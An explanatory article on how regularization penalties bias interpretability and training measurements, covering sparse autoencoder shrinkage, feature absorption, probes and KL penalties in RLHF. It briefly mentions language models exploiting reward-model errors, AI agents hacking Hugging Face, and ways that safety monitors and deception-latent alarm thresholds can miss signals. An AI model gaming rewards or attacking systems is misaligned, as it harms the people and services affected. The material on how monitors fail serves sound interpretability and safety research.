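# How Regularization Penalties Bias What Alignment Tools Measure

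## What does a penalty do to a measured quantity?

Regularization adds a term, called a penalty, to a fitting problem. The penalty counts some property of the solution other than its fit against it, most often its size or the number of its nonzero parts. The penalty strength, usually written λ, sets how much the penalty counts. Statisticians have fitted models this way for more than half a century. Many of the tools researchers use to inspect language models now include penalties, as do the procedures developers use to train them. Examples are a sparsity penalty in the dictionaries that split a model's internal state into parts, a penalty on how far training moves a model from where it started, and a penalty on long written reasoning.

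Researchers usually add a penalty because the problem would otherwise be unworkable or require too much computation. The penalty also shifts the solution, so measurements made with the finished tool include that shift. Its size varies widely, but the basic mechanism can be shown in one line of algebra.

### Estimates, bias and variance

An estimate is an approximation, computed from limited data, of a quantity that cannot be observed in full. For example, a pollster can survey 1,000 voters to estimate a party's support across the whole electorate. Another 1,000 voters would give a slightly different figure, and the estimate's variance measures how widely such figures spread around their own average. Surveying more voters reduces the variance. But if the pollster rings only landlines, and landline owners lean towards one party, the estimates will tend to miss in the same direction, however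 many landlines the pollster rings. The bias is the average estimate minus the true value. An estimate's average squared error equals its squared bias plus its variance, so a method can lower that error by accepting a little bias to remove a lot of variance.

Research on the insides of neural networks seldom reports the bias or variance of its estimates. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that it should. They study circuits, the small sub-networks that researchers hold responsible for a particular behavior. They want to know a connection's average causal importance over every input of the relevant kind. Nobody can compute that, so researchers usually estimate it by averaging over a finite set of prompts. When Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts, reworded them or changed the method's settings, the procedure returned very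 different circuits for the same model and task. Resampling exposes this kind of variance but not bias, because a heavily penalized tool can return nearly the same wrong value on every run and therefore look reliable.

### What researchers read from a language model

A language model splits text into pieces called tokens, and at each layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. The individual entries are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the model is thought to represent as directions in the space of activations. The survey defines features more broadly, as any geometric structure that both predicts a concept and causally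 affects its expression, but most of the tools assume directions.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a trained dictionary of such directions. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list z of non-negative numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of the corresponding directions. Each entry of the list is a latent, and a latent may or may not match a feature that the model really has. Standard training minimizes, averaged over a large number of activations,

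‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation and ‖z‖₁, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the sizes of the active latents. L0 is simply how many latents are active. Researchers usually hold every decoder direction at length one. Otherwise training could halve all the latents and double all the directions, which would halve the penalty and leave the dictionary exactly as dense as before.

A probe is a simpler tool, a small and often linear classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a concept such as deception. It shows that information about the concept can be decoded from the activations, but not whether the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues say that determining this takes targeted interventions.

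The other penalized objects come from training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response the higher score. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. The reward model has errors, and a language model that training pushes towards a high score and nothing else may end up exploiting them. The usual objective, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it, is therefore the average reward minus β times a KL divergence, where β is the penalty strength. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how different two probability distributions are:

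KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

Here P is the model in training and Q is the reference model, usually a copy from before reinforcement learning began. If a question has two possible answers, and the reference model gives each half the time while the trained model gives one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so the divergence is not a true distance. Long texts have too many possible responses to sum over, so training code often estimates the penalty token by token, from the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the token that the model in training produced. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a short textbook, covers the whole procedure and describes published results in the area as often noisy and hard to reproduce across settings.

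The last example is the chain of thought, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, defines as the text a model emits while reasoning to itself. Much current safety practice depends on people or other models reading that text. Levine mentions that investigators used transcripts of AI agents' reasoning to reconstruct the agents' July 2026 hack of Hugging Face.

### Why fit with a penalty at all?

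The natural way to define a sparse description is as the one with the fewest nonzero entries that rebuilds the data to a given accuracy. Natarajan (1995), in *Sparse Approximate Solutions to Linear-Systems*, showed that finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. Foster, Karloff and Thaler (2014), in *Variable Selection is Hard*, proved, under a standard assumption about complexity, that no fast algorithm can guarantee even an approximate solution, even when it may use considerably more nonzero entries than necessary. Their result holds even if an exact sparse solution is known to exist.

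These statements describe the worst case, and the problem is often easier in practice. The solvers in *Fast Best Subset Selection* (2018) aim for good approximate answers with around a million candidate variables, provided there are few observations. A dictionary for a language model poses a different problem of scale, because a classical method would have to run a new search for every activation. An SAE avoids the search by predicting all the latents in one pass through the encoder. Gradient descent trains that encoder by following slopes, but L0 has no slope to follow because the count of active latents stays constant under small changes and then jumps.

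Unlike L0, L1 has a slope, and for a fixed dictionary it also makes the problem convex, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Tibshirani and Wasserman explain the choice of L1 in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*. Among penalties that raise the size of each entry to a power p, only those with p at most 1 produce exact zeros, and only those with p at least 1 are convex, so only p = 1 does both. But substituting L1 for L0 carries no general guarantee. *A Risk Ratio Comparison of l0 and l1 Penalized Regression* (2015) constructs a case where the error under L1 is larger than the error under L0 by an arbitrarily large factor.

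The other reason to add a penalty is instability. A dictionary with 2,048 directions for activations of 512 numbers can rebuild the same activation in many different ways, and without some further preference, nothing determines which one is used. Ordinary regression has a milder version of this problem. If two predictors are nearly identical, a fit can put a huge positive weight on one and a huge negative weight on the other, then reverse them on a slightly different sample. Even with their sparsity constraint, SAEs trained from different random seeds can learn substantially different latents. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, a small extra penalty on the squared weights increased the share of latents that recurred across three seeds in a small language model. It also roughly doubled the success rate of steering, which means changing a model's behavior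 by pushing its activations along a chosen direction.

### The one-dimensional case

Suppose that a single feature is present with true strength a, and the tool must report a strength f that is zero or more. With an L1 penalty it minimizes

(a − f)² + λf

The slope of this expression in f is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero at f = a − λ/2. If a is smaller than λ/2, the slope is already positive at f = 0, so the expression only increases from there and the best report is zero. The best report is always below a positive true value, however small λ is, because the squared error is flat around f = a. Lowering the report slightly from there barely increases the squared error, while the penalty falls by λ per unit of reduction in f.

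With a squared penalty, λf², the slope of the loss is −2(a − f) + 2λf, which is zero at f = a/(1 + λ). An L0 penalty adds λ to the loss whenever f is nonzero, regardless of its size. The loss is then a² at f = 0 and λ at f = a, so the tool reports a unchanged when a² exceeds λ, and zero otherwise.

| True strength | L1, λ = 0.5 | Squared, λ = 0.5 | L0, λ = 0.5 | L0, λ = 0.0625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
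| 2 | 1.75 | 1.33 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

L1 subtracts 0.25 from every surviving signal, an effect statisticians call shrinkage. The strongest signal falls from 2 to 1.75, losing an eighth of its size. The middle one falls from 0.5 to 0.25, losing half, and the weakest disappears. This also distorts comparisons, since the strongest signal now measures seven times the middle one instead of four. Ranking features by measured strength therefore gives the right order among the survivors but exaggerates how much the top ones dominate. The squared penalty shrinks every signal by a third, which preserves their ratios and removes none of them. L0 either leaves a signal at full size or sets it to zero.

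In the L0 column for λ = 0.5, a signal is lost that L1 half preserves, because the same λ gives the two penalties different cutoffs, √0.5 (about 0.71) for L0 and 0.25 for L1. Lowering the L0 strength to 0.0625 matches the cutoffs. Both penalties then drop the same signal, and only L1 misstates the other two. A value of λ is therefore hard to interpret without its formula. Tibshirani and Wasserman put a factor of one half in front of the squared error, so their λ is half of the one here. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* gives the same one-feature derivation for sparse autoencoders but divides the squared error by the number of dimensions d, so the amount removed from each feature becomes λd/2. For activations of 512 numbers, a strength of only 0.002 removes 0.51. How often the feature occurs doesn't matter in that derivation, because the penalty and the error both arise only when it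 is present.

More data does not remove the bias that a penalty adds. In a noisy version of the example, each reading of *a* has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its variance is 0.04. Reporting the raw reading gives an average squared error of 0.04 at any true strength. The squared penalty with λ = 0.5 cuts the variance to 0.018. For a true strength of 0.2, it adds a squared bias of only 0.004, for a total error of 0.022, just over half the raw error. For a true strength of 2, the squared bias is 0.44, and the total error is more than eleven times the raw error. Averaging 100 readings before fitting reduces the raw error to 0.0004, but even for the weak signal the penalized error remains about 0.005, nearly all of it bias.

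A statistician would respond by lowering λ as the data accumulate, but interpretability researchers generally don't. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that in classical problems the number of active components is an unknown fact about the data, whereas for an SAE researchers choose it to balance readability against accuracy. So the penalty stays at full strength however many activations are used in training.

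With several features at once, the penalty's effect is more complicated because dictionary directions overlap, so a loss on one latent can appear as a gain on another. Tibshirani and Wasserman show that in L1-penalized regression, the sizes of the selected coefficients always sum to less than they would in an unpenalized fit of the same variables. An individual coefficient can still be larger than its unpenalized value if the variables are correlated. It is therefore safe to say that L1 underestimates totals, but for any one latent, underestimation is only a good default assumption. Real SAEs do show the effect, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues describe as "systematic underestimation of feature activations".

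### What statisticians did about large effects

All of this would have been familiar to regression specialists in the 1990s. L1-penalized regression is called the lasso, for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", and the shrinkage was intentional. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, presented the method as a compromise between two older ones. Best subset selection, the L0 approach, gives interpretable models, but small changes in the data can produce a completely different selection. Ridge regression, which uses the squared penalty, is stable but sets no coefficients to zero. Tibshirani offered the lasso as a way to get both exact zeros and stability while accepting some bias.

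His worked example used data on men about to have prostate surgery, with eight candidate predictors of a substance in the blood. The lasso and subset selection kept the same three predictors. Compared with the full unpenalized model, the coefficients from subset selection tended to be larger, and the lasso's were smaller. The two methods therefore agreed on which predictors mattered but not on how much they mattered. The same split between selection and size recurs with sparse autoencoders.

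In *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties* (2001), Fan and Li argued that a good penalty should leave large effects nearly unbiased, set small ones exactly to zero, and give an estimate that changes continuously with the data. L1 produces zeros and is continuous, but it shifts every large effect by a constant. L0 leaves large effects unchanged, but its estimate jumps at the cutoff. The squared penalty never produces zeros. Fan and Li proposed a penalty that behaves like L1 near zero, then levels off and stays constant beyond a certain effect size. With the cutoff at 0.25 to match the L1 column above, and their recommended setting for where the penalty becomes constant, it gives estimates of 2, 0.25 and 0, so the strong signal is unchanged but the middle one is still halved.

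A repair that takes less computation is to use L1 to select which entries are nonzero, then refit those entries without the penalty. In the example, this restores 2 and 0.5 exactly, but the 0.2 stays at zero because refitting only adjusts the entries that L1 kept.

Some shrinkage is often useful for prediction, even though it biases the estimates. Tibshirani and Wasserman warn that even if someone could compute best subset selection at scale, it is not clear that they should prefer it to the lasso, because its lack of shrinkage may do harm when the data are noisy. They cite later work in which best subset selection performed well only when the signal was very strong relative to the noise. The bias becomes a problem when a researcher treats a shrunken coefficient as a measurement of how strongly a model represents something.

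### A penalty in the tool and a penalty in training

So far the penalty has been part of the measuring tool. To train an SAE, researchers freeze the language model, record its activations and fit the dictionary to them, so the penalty doesn't change the model. If the dictionary gives a feature's strength as 0.25 when the true value is 0.5, the measurement is wrong. Other researchers can check it by refitting the dictionary with a different λ, or by putting the reconstructed activation back into the model and measuring how much the output changes. The same is true of a penalty on a probe's weights.

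A KL penalty during RLHF changes the model itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as penalizing the model for raising the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference model. Training therefore produces a model somewhere between the reference model and the one that the reward alone would have produced. Someone who samples its answers measures them correctly, but would be wrong to treat them as showing only what the human raters preferred, because the answers also reflect the reference model and the choice of β. A penalty on long reasoning works in the same way. A monitor can read a shortened chain of thought correctly and still go wrong by assuming that whatever the text leaves out played no part in the answer.

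Such cases stretch the usual meaning of "bias". A penalized tool is biased in the textbook sense that the value it reports differs from the true value. After a penalized training run, the reading may be exact, and "bias" means that it no longer supports the inference people draw from it. A biased tool can often be repaired afterward with some extra fitting, but undoing a training penalty means training another model without it, which takes the data, reward model and computing budget of the original run. Without that second model, there may be no way to tell how much of a monitor's reading is due to the penalty.

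Both kinds of penalty can affect the same measurement. A researcher might fit an L1-penalized dictionary to a chat model trained with a KL penalty and find that a feature is weaker there than in the base model. This could have at least three explanations: training weakened the feature, the KL penalty kept training from strengthening it, or the dictionary shrank it more in the chat model than in the base model. Refitting the dictionary can test only the last explanation.

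## Why do sparse autoencoders report features as weaker than they are?

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder subtracts a fixed vector from the activation h, multiplies the result by a matrix of weights and adds an offset to each entry. This gives one number per latent, its pre-activation. A function called ReLU then replaces every negative pre-activation with zero:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

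The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent, sums the results and puts the fixed vector back:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights and offsets of the encoder and decoder to minimize the squared error plus the L1 penalty. For a single feature, the reported strength that minimizes this total is again λ/2 below the true strength, and the encoder can produce this value by lowering the latent's offset by λ/2.

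When several latents are active, the amount each one loses depends on how their directions overlap. Suppose two latents are active together, and c is the cosine of the angle between their directions. Minimizing the loss lowers each latent's activation by (λ/2)/(1 + c). With λ = 0.5, a latent that is active alone loses 0.25. It loses 0.17 next to a partner with c = 0.5, and 0.5 next to one with c = −0.5, because the contributions of the second pair partly cancel, so both activations can shrink with little effect on the reconstruction. The reduction therefore varies from token to token, depending on which other latents are active.

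### How researchers found the bias

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, credit Wright and Sharkey with drawing attention to the problem in early 2024. Wright and Sharkey trained L1 dictionaries with 2,048 directions on each layer of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, and compared the length (the norm) of each reconstruction with the length of the activation it was meant to match. If the penalty was shrinking the latents, the reconstructions should come out short. They did, at every layer but the last:

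| Layer | Active latents per token | Reconstruction length ÷ input length | Same, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 17 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 46 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 39 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Their repair inserts one multiplier per latent between the encoder and the decoder, then trains the multipliers and the decoder without the penalty. The encoder stays frozen, so the same latents stay active on the same tokens. Freezing it was necessary because whenever they retrained any part of the encoder, far more latents became active and the dictionary lost its sparsity. The extra training converged within 20 to 30 million tokens, whereas the original run made six passes over 100 million.

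In the first five layers, the repair removed between 45% and 80% of the shortfall in length, but it cut the squared error by only 9%. Wright and Sharkey also put the reconstructions back into the language model and measured its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The repair removed 24% of the increase in perplexity that the original dictionaries had caused. Training only the multipliers, which leaves every direction unchanged, cut the squared error by 6% and removed 16% of the increase in perplexity.

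They suspected that features missing from the dictionary explained some of the remaining shortfall. A calculation by Rajamanoharan and colleagues supports this. If a dictionary is unbiased but imperfect, the average squared length of its reconstructions equals that of the inputs minus the average squared error. So even without shrinkage, a dictionary that leaves 19% of the squared length unexplained would produce reconstructions about 90% as long as the inputs. A length ratio below 1 is therefore weak evidence of shrinkage by itself, and the change after refitting is more informative.

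Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a cleaner measure of shrinkage, γ, the number you divide every reconstruction by to minimize squared error. An unbiased dictionary has γ = 1 even if its reconstructions are inaccurate, and shrinkage pushes γ below 1. In a one-layer language model, γ for standard L1 dictionaries was below 1 and fell further as λ rose. They found the same pattern in Pythia-2.8B, about 40 times the size of the model Wright and Sharkey used.

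Wright and Sharkey's results suggest that adding the same constant back to every latent would not work as a substitute for retraining. In the one-feature calculation, the lost amount depends neither on a feature's strength nor on how often it occurs. In layer 5, the amount the repair restored was indeed almost unrelated to strength (a correlation of −0.08), but it rose with the logarithm of how often the latent was active (a correlation of 0.57). They had not predicted this relationship with frequency, and it means that common and rare latents need different corrections.

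### The refinement test

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adapted a more direct test from older work on sparse regression:

1. Run the encoder on a set of activations and record which latents are nonzero for each one.
2. Freeze that record and the decoder, so that no latent can switch on and no direction can move.
3. Adjust only the sizes of the recorded latents, keeping them at zero or above, to minimize the squared error without any penalty.
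4. Compare the new sizes with those that the encoder reported.

If the encoder's sizes were already the best ones for the latents it chose, they would not change. If it made errors in both directions, some latents would grow and others would shrink, with no change on average. If a penalty on size had made the latents too small, they would grow on average.

Gao and colleagues ran the test on L1 dictionaries and on TopK dictionaries, which keep the k largest latents for each token and have no penalty in the loss. Activations grew on average in the L1 dictionaries but not in the TopK ones. The reconstruction error fell in both, because careful optimization can nearly always improve on the quick estimates of a one-pass encoder, so a falling error alone doesn't reveal shrinkage.

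In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (July 2026) repeated the test on a toy model whose true features are known. The model compresses 32 synthetic features into 8 numbers and represents 22 of those features well. Bal trained dictionaries of 128 directions on those 8 numbers and compared an L1 dictionary with a TopK dictionary, each with about four active latents. On 5,000 held-out activations, refinement removed 91.2% of the L1 dictionary's squared error and raised its active latents by 22.5% on average, so the encoder's original values were about 18% below the refined ones. For TopK, refinement removed 64.8% of the error but lowered the average size by only 0.05%.

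The 22.5% figure is good evidence for the direction of the bias, but it shouldn't be applied to language models, and Bal warns against treating any of the toy model's absolute numbers as a benchmark. The toy result also makes resizing look more effective than it is. Gao and colleagues found that refinement closed only part of the accuracy gap between L1 and TopK dictionaries. Similarly, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a standard dictionary's directions and learned new scales and offsets for its latents, which removed the shrinkage but recovered only a small part of the advantage of their own design. This suggests that L1 training had also produced worse directions, which resizing can't fix. Wrong or merged features can remain after every correction described here.

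The refined sizes may not be the true ones either, because they are only the best sizes for a given decoder and set of latents. If the encoder has dropped a weak feature, refinement can inflate the size of a surviving latent whose direction overlaps with that feature's.

### Designs that separate selection from size

An L1 penalty is meant to limit which latents are active, but it also shrinks the values of those that are. The gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues separates these effects by using two encoder paths. One path, the gate, decides whether a latent is active, and the other estimates its size. Both use the same directions, with separate scales and offsets, but the L1 penalty applies only to the gate. Because the gate's on/off output provides no gradient for training, the gate is also trained to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. In their tests,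 γ was close to 1, indicating little shrinkage, and gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as standard SAEs for a comparable reconstruction. Each training step takes 50% more computation, although total training time usually rises by less.

JumpReLU dictionaries get a similar separation with a single path. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) points out that an ordinary ReLU encoder can underestimate features for a reason separate from the penalty's effect on size. A latent's pre-activation is often slightly positive when its feature is absent. If it gets as high as 0.3, the encoder can remove these false activations by lowering the offset by 0.3, but this also subtracts 0.3 from every genuine activation. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold θ, sets everything below θ to zero and leaves everything above it unchanged. Training minimizes the squared error plus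 λ times L0, so the penalty acts on the number of active latents and not on their size.

A drawback of JumpReLU is that neither its jump nor L0 has a usable slope at the threshold θ, so training estimates one from the pre-activations in a narrow window around θ. The estimates are noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide. JumpReLU also produces more latents that are active on over 10% of tokens, and these tend to be harder to interpret. They were rare in tests on Google's Gemma 2 9B, making up fewer than 80 of a dictionary's 131,000 latents (under 0.06%).

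Anthropic had run into the same side effect earlier, when it tried flattening the penalty instead of moving it. Its *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes replacing L1 with a tanh function, which levels off for strong latents much as Fan and Li's penalty does. This improved the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, often by a wide margin, but the new dictionaries had many more very frequent latents and were much harder to interpret. The team could not fix this and set the method aside. A year later, the training recipe in *Circuits Updates* (2025) used the tanh penalty again, combined with JumpReLU and a small extra term to keep latents from becoming permanently inactive.

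With the settings in that recipe, shrinkage almost disappears in the one-feature calculation. The penalty for one latent is 20 × tanh(4f), which is practically 20 for any f above 1. Dropping a feature of strength a adds a² to the loss, so keeping it lowers the loss only when a is above about 4.5. At that strength, the penalty's slope is effectively zero, so it doesn't shrink the feature and works almost exactly like an L0 penalty of 20. A strength of 4.5 is fairly small in this recipe, which scales activations of 4,096 numbers to an average length of 64.

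P-annealing also approximates L0. It penalizes the sum of the sizes, each raised to a power p, and lowers p towards zero during training. *Aligned Training* (2026) tested this on Pythia-160M and found that about 27% of the dictionary's latents were dead, meaning they never became active. The paper's own training method brought the share close to zero.

The adaptive elastic net SAE of Chaudhry and colleagues keeps an L1 penalty but gives each latent its own weight. Its loss is

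½‖h − ĥ‖² + λ₁ Σ wᵢ|zᵢ| + λ₂‖z‖²

The weight wᵢ depends on how the running average of a latent's activity, including tokens where it is zero, compares with the average for the most active 5% of latents. With the published settings, a latent at a quarter of that reference level gets a weight of 2, and one at a hundredth gets the maximum of 10. The most active latents have weights below 1 and shrink less than under plain L1. But a rare latent can get a high weight even if it is strong whenever it appears, which would be a problem if it represented something like deception.

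In theory the weighting removes shrinkage from established features, but some remained in practice. On Pythia-70m, where plain L1 shrank features by up to about 25%, the new design scored 0.876 on the paper's shrinkage measure (higher means less shrinkage) and TopK scored 0.954, with about 128 active latents each. On Llama 3.1 8B, the new design explained 47% of the variance in the activations, compared with 66% for TopK. It did better on dead latents, which made up 39% of its dictionary and 80% of TopK's. That comparison puts TopK at a disadvantage, however, because Chaudhry and colleagues trained every design without the extra terms that usually keep latents alive.

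### Removing the penalty altogether

TopK dictionaries have no λ. The encoder keeps the k largest pre-activations, sets the others to zero, and trains on squared error alone. This makes sparsity easy to choose, since k is the number of active latents. But a latent that never ranks among the top k gets no training signal and may stay dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

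They also listed the fixed budget as a limitation, since every token gets exactly k latents however much information it carries. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) investigates whether a TopK latent becomes unreliable when its value lies near the cutoff. Other latents on the same token can push it out of the top k even if its own feature is as strong as before. This bias differs from shrinkage because the reading drops to zero instead of falling by a set amount.

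*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which relaxes TopK's budget of k active latents per token. It keeps the n × k largest values in a batch of n tokens, so some tokens can have more than k active latents and others fewer. In the paper's experiments, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, its reconstructions had lower squared error than JumpReLU's, but they damaged the language model's predictions more at two of the three sparsity levels.

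BatchTopK still needs the extra term for dead latents. It also can't work in quite the same way after training, because a reading shouldn't depend on which other texts are in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to one fixed threshold for all latents, estimated from the smallest values kept in training batches. A latent whose values are typically small is more likely to fall below this shared threshold than below its own JumpReLU threshold.

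Without a penalty on size, TopK can avoid shrinkage, but the sizes it produces can still depend partly on the training seed. Two latents pointing 60 degrees to either side of an axis, each with size 1, can rebuild a component of length 1 along that axis because their sideways parts cancel. A single latent pointing along the axis does it with half the total size. L1 penalizes the pair more, whereas TopK penalizes neither solution as long as both fit within k. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this ambiguity in TopK dictionaries for GPT-2, along the direction in which activations vary most. Adding an L1 term back to the TopK loss made the most important latents more similar across five training seeds. It also reduced the share of the top 50 latents that were only slightly aligned with the dominant direction, from 93.6% without the term to 73% at the strongest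 penalty.

### Which designs are in use

Several large public collections of dictionaries now use designs without L1. One is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters, and all its dictionaries use JumpReLU. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) replaced the plain L0 penalty with one on the squared distance between the number of active latents and a target. This avoids much of the trial and error of choosing λ, but it penalizes too few active latents as well as too many. They also added a separate penalty on latents that activate very often, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that it prevented such latents from forming.

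The Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope collections use TopK. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses both, along with the JumpReLU dictionaries from the first Gemma Scope. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning models, uses TopK specifically to avoid shrinkage. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK throughout, and *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extends the gated design to examine whether opposite features need separate latents. Shrinkage therefore mainly affects older results and new work that reuses L1 dictionaries.

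### When does shrinkage change a conclusion?

Researchers often use a latent to rank inputs. For example, to work out what it represents, they usually look at the texts on which it is strongest. Shrinkage does little harm here, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the order of the texts. But the amount subtracted varies with the other active latents, so texts with similar strengths can swap places, though a large difference will survive. With λ = 0.5, a true strength of 1.00 becomes 0.75 if the latent is active alone, while 0.95 becomes 0.78 if it is active with a partner with c = 0.5.

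The autoencoder sets any feature strength below the cutoff to zero. A search for every text that activates a deception latent would therefore miss texts where the feature is weak, and refinement cannot recover them. JumpReLU and TopK also set weak signals to zero, although they estimate the strength of the remaining signals more accurately.

Even within one latent, the ratio between two readings is unreliable, because subtracting a constant from both exaggerates it. The order of readings from different latents can also change, since Wright and Sharkey's repair restored more to frequent latents than to rare ones. A researcher who ranks a model's features by average strength could put a common feature below a rarer one that is actually weaker.

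Shrinkage causes problems for alarm thresholds set as absolute numbers. Suppose a monitor flags any text on which a latent exceeds 1.0. The feature's true strength must exceed 1.25 to trigger it when λ = 0.5, and 1.5 when λ = 1, so copying a threshold between dictionaries with different λ changes the monitor's sensitivity. Choosing the threshold from labeled examples passed through the same dictionary mostly avoids this, because their activations have shrunk too, but it has to be repeated for every new dictionary.

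Underreported activations can also make steering doses too small, because researchers often set a latent to some multiple of its highest observed value. If the true maximum is 2 and the dictionary reports 1.75, a fivefold boost gives 8.75 instead of 10, which may not matter much. If the true maximum is 0.5 and the dictionary reports 0.25, the same boost gives 1.25 instead of 2.5, half the intended dose. The shortfall is proportionally largest for the weakest features, so researchers who steer many features this way could wrongly conclude that the weakest ones have no effect on the model's behavior. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns more generally that the same coefficient in two dictionaries may not be an equal intervention, and recommends recording how each steering strength changes the activation itself.

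## Which features does a sparsity target merge or hide?

JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries mostly avoid shrinkage, but they still limit how many latents can be active, and that limit influences which features the dictionary learns. A dictionary can often rebuild an activation with fewer latents by merging two features into one latent, or by leaving a general latent at zero wherever a more specific one can replace it. The reconstruction can stay perfect in both cases, and the refinement test won't detect the change because it only adjusts sizes.

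### How a general latent acquires holes

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1 whenever "short" appears. A dictionary with one latent for each direction rebuilds the activation exactly, using two latents of size 1. If the second latent instead pointed halfway between the two directions, it could rebuild the activation by itself, with a size of √2, the length of the two directions' sum.

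| On the word "short" | Separate latents | Merged latent |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" latent | 1 | 0 |
| "Short" latent | 1 | 1.41 |
| L1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| L0 | 2 | 1 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |

The encoder only has to subtract the "short" direction from the general latent's weights, so that latent's pre-activation on "short" becomes 1 − 1 = 0. The general latent still activates at 1 on other words that start with S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption because the "short" latent absorbs the "starts with S" direction.

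The L1 penalty falls steadily as absorption proceeds. If the "short" latent takes over a share δ of the "starts with S" direction, the two latents have sizes 1 − δ and √(1 + δ²). Their sum falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1, so the penalty pushes gradient descent toward full absorption throughout. A TopK dictionary gains nothing from partial absorption, since both latents stay active, but full absorption frees one of its k places for another feature. *C2R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) proves both results for features of any strength.

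*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows more generally that an optimal L1 dictionary cannot contain a latent that is active only when another one is, unless the two point in the same direction. A "labrador" latent therefore can't coexist with a "dog" latent that covers all dogs. Either the "dog" latent disappears and only the breeds remain, which researchers call feature splitting, or it remains but is active only for dogs without a latent of their own. Widening the dictionary splits features further, and in the limit an optimal dictionary can have one latent per data point.

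Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an L1 dictionary for GPT-2 Small and found none that broke this rule on the kind of text used for training. Some pairs broke it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and most of those were parent-child pairs. So if a dictionary contains no parent-child pairs, we can conclude very little about whether the model represents hierarchies.

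An L0 penalty can make a dictionary lose specific features and keep only a general one. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider a family such as fruits, where each member's direction is a shared part of length 1 plus its own part of length α. If k members are present at once, separate latents incur a penalty of λk and leave no error, while a single "fruit" latent incurs a penalty of only λ but leaves an error of α²k. The single latent has the lower total loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), which for α = 0.5 is 0.5 with two fruits present and 0.33 with four. TopK dictionaries trained on synthetic data switched between separate latents and a single shared one within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept the shared latent alongside some specific ones. Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, although most papers reserve the word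 for cases where a general latent fails to fire on some examples it should cover.

### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in a real model, Gemma 2 2B, using each token's first letter, a concept whose true value they could look up. They gave the model prompts that list a few words with their first letters and end with a new word. They trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 26 letters on the activations at that new word, holding out a fifth of the words for testing. They then used the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe as a classifier for the same letter. The dictionaries came from the first Gemma Scope collection and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. All of them used JumpReLU and had no L1 penalty.

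None of the dictionaries matched the probes. When L0 was low, the letter latents tended to have high precision (most tokens that activated them did start with the letter) but low recall (they missed many tokens that did). When L0 was high, the pattern reversed. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second.

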